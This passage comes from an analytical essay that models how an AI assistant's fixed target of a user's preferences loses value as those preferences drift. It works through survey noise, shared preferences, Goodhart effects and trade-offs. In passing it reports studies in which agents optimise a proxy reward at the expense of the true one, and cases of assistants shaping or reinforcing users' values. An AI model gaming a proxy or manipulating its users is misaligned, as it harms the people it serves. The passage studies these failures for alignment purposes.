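A floor of 70% may be too high for some preferences. Anusic and Schimmack attributed 42 to 56% of the reliable differences in life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood to changing influences, which would put the floor for those measures at 44 to 58%. These measures aren't preferences, but nobody has good estimates of the stable component of opinions, goals or tastes.

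Some evidence doesn't fit any row. Among the German activists followed by Smallenbroek and colleagues, openness to change correlated at 0.54 to 0.67 between surveys about three and a half years apart. If the questionnaire's reliability was 0.7, annual stability could be anywhere from 0.93 to 0.99. Studies of tastes mostly measure how well a recommender predicts the next song or film, and studies of advance directives mostly count how many people changed their answers, so neither gives the correlation between a person's old and new weights.

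### An inaccurate start

An AI never knows someone's preferences perfectly on the starting date. If it learns them from a survey with a reliability of R, the correlation between people's survey scores and their true scores is √R. The Dutch values questionnaire had an estimated reliability of 0.55, so a target based on one survey has a correlation of √0.55 ≈ 0.74 with what people want that day.

In the model, such a target loses 26% of the value on the first day. A target that was perfect at the start and kept 98% of its value each year would lose only 22% over 12 years. With both the initial loss and the drift, a target would keep 58% (0.74 × 0.785) after 12 years. It would fall to 50% after about 20 years, compared with 34 years from drift alone.

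A more accurate initial target could therefore be worth more than frequent updates. If the assistant surveyed Ana four times at the start and averaged her answers, the reliability would rise from 0.55 to 0.83, and the target would keep 91% of the value on the first day. Ten years later it would keep 74%, about the same as a new target based on a single survey. Combining the old and new answers would work better than replacing the old target with a single new survey.

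These figures assume that the errors in the four surveys are independent.

### Preferences that everyone shares

So far, the model covers only how Ana's preferences differ from other people's. But nearly everyone shares some preferences, such as for a dry flat over a damp one. An old target also gets these shared preferences right, but rank-order correlations don't measure them.

Let q be the share of the total squared weight that comes from shared preferences. If those stay the same:

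retained value = q + (1 − q) × ρ

With q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.80, retained value is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90. If ρ is multiplied by 0.98 each year, a perfectly accurate target would lose 10% of its value in 11 years instead of five, and 20% in about 25 years. Shared preferences also reduce the effect of survey noise. A target based on one survey with a reliability of 0.55 would keep 84% of the value on the first day, instead of 74%.

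How much people's preferences overlap depends on the subject. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* cites earlier research in which people shared about half of the lasting variation in their ratings of facial attractiveness, though this depended on how varied the faces were. Preferences for voices were much more individual. In the 50-year American study of personality, the correlation between two random people's profiles was 0.25. With that overlap, a ρ of 0.80 would give a retained value of 0.85.

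A high score is weaker evidence that a target fits a particular person when the score includes preferences everyone shares. With q = 0.5, an AI that used a stranger's preferences as Ana's target would keep 50% of the value, so a target that kept 60% would capture very little that is specific to her.

Shared preferences can also drift, as openness to change did in the German population survey. The formula would then overstate how much value the target keeps.

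### When the AI has more options

An old target keeps the same share of value whether there are two options or 1,000, but the amount lost grows with the number of options because a larger set contains better ones. The table shows the average score of the chosen option at ρ = 0.80, in standard deviations above a random choice.

| Number of options | Chosen by present preferences | Chosen by old preferences | Loss |
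|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.65 |

If a more capable assistant can find and compare 1,000 flats instead of two, Ana loses almost six times as much from its outdated target, but she is still far better off than when it compared only two. The best of 1,000 flats by her old preferences (2.59) suits her better now than the best of 100 by her present ones (2.51).

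This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once someone tries to maximise it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this form "benign". When the true goal and the error in the measure both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the options the AI picks keep getting better as it selects more strongly. But among the highest-scoring options, the correlation between the measure and the goal falls towards zero. The top ten flats that Ana's assistant picked out of a million would all be good, but its scores would barely help predict which of them she would like best.

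Experiments suggest that this can be too optimistic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) starts from a similar model, in which the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise. Under that model, more optimisation should always raise the true reward. In the paper's experiments, the true reward rose and then fell, perhaps because the noise did not follow the simple model. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) often found the same pattern. It measures the mismatch by the angle between the true and proxy reward functions, much like the angle between Ana's old and new weights.

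*The Effects of Reward Misspecification (2022)* tested AI agents in four environments and found that they could pursue a proxy at the expense of the true reward even when the two were positively correlated. The correlation was lower for fully trained agents than for agents early in training, but it was still high.

One reason is that a correlation describes a particular set of options. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) defines it over options drawn at random, but an AI that searches hard will find unusual ones. Ana's old love of quiet might be a good guide to what she wants now among ordinary flats, but a powerful search could find a perfectly silent cabin 50 miles from anyone she knows. These experiments tested proxies that were flawed from the start, not ones that had gone out of date, so we don't know how soon an old target would fail this way.

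### Trade-offs and uneven drift

The model assumes that a flat's features are unrelated, but a flat that is better in one way is usually worse in another. Central flats, for example, tend to be small. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that decisions are difficult because of such trade-offs, since anyone would choose an option that was best in every way.

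In one of his examples, a person gives two features weights of 0.75 and 0.25, but the decision-maker wrongly gives them 0.5 each. If the features are uncorrelated, the scores from the two sets of weights have a correlation of 0.89. If the features trade off strongly, with a correlation of −0.93, the correlation between the scores drops to about 0.35.

McClelland then calculates how much value is lost by using the wrong weights when the best available options lie on a quarter-circle, so that each gain on one feature requires a loss on the other. The wrong weights lead to an option worth 90% of the maximum, which is numerically close to the 0.89. But a random option on the same curve would be worth about 81%, so the wrong weights keep only 46% of the possible gain over random choice. For difficult choices, the table of years could therefore greatly overstate how long a fixed target remains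 a fair proxy.

The loss is usually small if the target ranks the person's priorities in the right order. On the same curve, when the true weight on a feature is 0.25, any estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 yields at least 95% of the maximum. Swapping the two weights yields 60%, which is worse than choosing at random. For Ana's assistant, whether she now prefers space to location matters more than exactly how much she prefers it.

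When there are only a few good options, preferences can drift without causing any loss until a different option becomes best. McClelland describes a police department choosing handgun ammunition by its stopping power and by how unlikely it was to kill. Whatever weights the department gave these two criteria, the best choice was always one of the same three bullets out of 80. One bullet was best for any weight on stopping power from 0.33 to 0.54, so the department's priorities could have changed quite a lot without changing the best choice. But if the weight had risen from 0.5 to 0.7, keeping the old choice would have delivered only 65% of the maximum.

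Preferences also drift at different rates, and a single ρ averages over them. Suppose Ana's strong preferences carry three-quarters of her total squared weight and correlate at 0.95 with their old values, while her weak ones carry the rest and correlate at 0.50. Her retained value is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.84, higher than the simple average of 0.73. Australians' values followed roughly this pattern over two years. But if an assistant handles only one part of Ana's life, and her preferences there are unstable, its target could retain much less than 0.84.

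### Reversals, permanent decisions and new circumstances

Suppose Ana has 100 equally important preferences, and one of them reverses completely while the rest stay the same. The correlation between her old and new weights is (99 − 1) / 100 = 0.98, the same as after a year of ordinary drift at 0.98. The average loss across all her choices is also the same, at 2%.

But if the reversed preference is about whether to have children, an AI acting on the old one could make a terrible mistake. The result about near-ties doesn't apply here, because choices that depend mainly on that preference will be wrong by a wide margin. McClelland thinks keeping 95% of the maximum would be good enough for most decisions, but notes that even a 5% loss might be unacceptable when health or safety is at stake.

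The model also treats each choice as if its effects ended at once. Suppose Ana's assistant knows her present weights perfectly and buys her a house that she can never sell. At 0.98 a year, the house's retained value falls to 55% after 30 years and averages 75% over that period. Updating the target every year wouldn't help, because she can't undo the purchase. If she rented instead and could move every year at no cost, she would average about 99%. When a decision is permanent, it makes sense for an assistant to look for options that let Ana change her mind, even if its target is up to date.

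New circumstances can make a target inaccurate even if the person's preferences don't drift. For example, a medical treatment or a kind of work may not have existed on the starting date. If it now carries 20% of the squared weight in Ana's decisions, a target that leaves it out will keep only √0.80, or 89%, of the value.

A perfect match with Ana's present preferences might not be enough either. In the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, people do better when their values suit the conditions around them, and those conditions can drift slowly or change suddenly. People rely on an assistant more when it agrees with them, so they can keep trusting it even as the values they share with it become less suited to those conditions. The researchers call this a "trust trap". Retained value would stay close to 100% throughout, because the assistant would still match the person's preferences.

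The model also leaves out any effect of the AI on Ana, such as the encouragement that made Derek an unhappy poet in Carroll and colleagues' example. The table of years covers only the drift that would happen without the AI's influence.

### One person is not a population

Nearly all the correlations behind the table compare people with one another, but the model uses them as if they described how one person's weights had changed. The two kinds of correlation should be close for someone with many preferences that all drift at the same rate. With only nine preferences, as in the Dutch panel's list of values, chance would spread individuals' correlations by roughly 0.12 around an average of 0.80, even if everyone's values were equally changeable.

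Some people are probably more changeable than others. Profile correlations in Leijen and colleagues' panel varied much more widely than they would if everyone were equally changeable, though survey noise accounts for some of the range. Keswani and colleagues sorted people by how consistent their answers and apparent decision rules were. Models trained on individuals made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

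Patterns between people also may not hold within a person. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* compared variation within individuals to variation in groups, using data from people measured many times, and found up to four times as much within individuals. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism* (2023), that study found that people who felt more fear also tended to avoid things more, but some individuals showed no such link over time, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

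Suppose an AI company has two million users, and after 11 years half of them have a ρ of 0.95 and half have a ρ of 0.65. The average is 0.80, the same as in the table for an annual stability of 0.98, but no user's target keeps 80% of its value. A million people would have little reason to update their targets, while the other million's targets would have fallen below 80% years earlier. The company can't tell from the average which group Ana is in.
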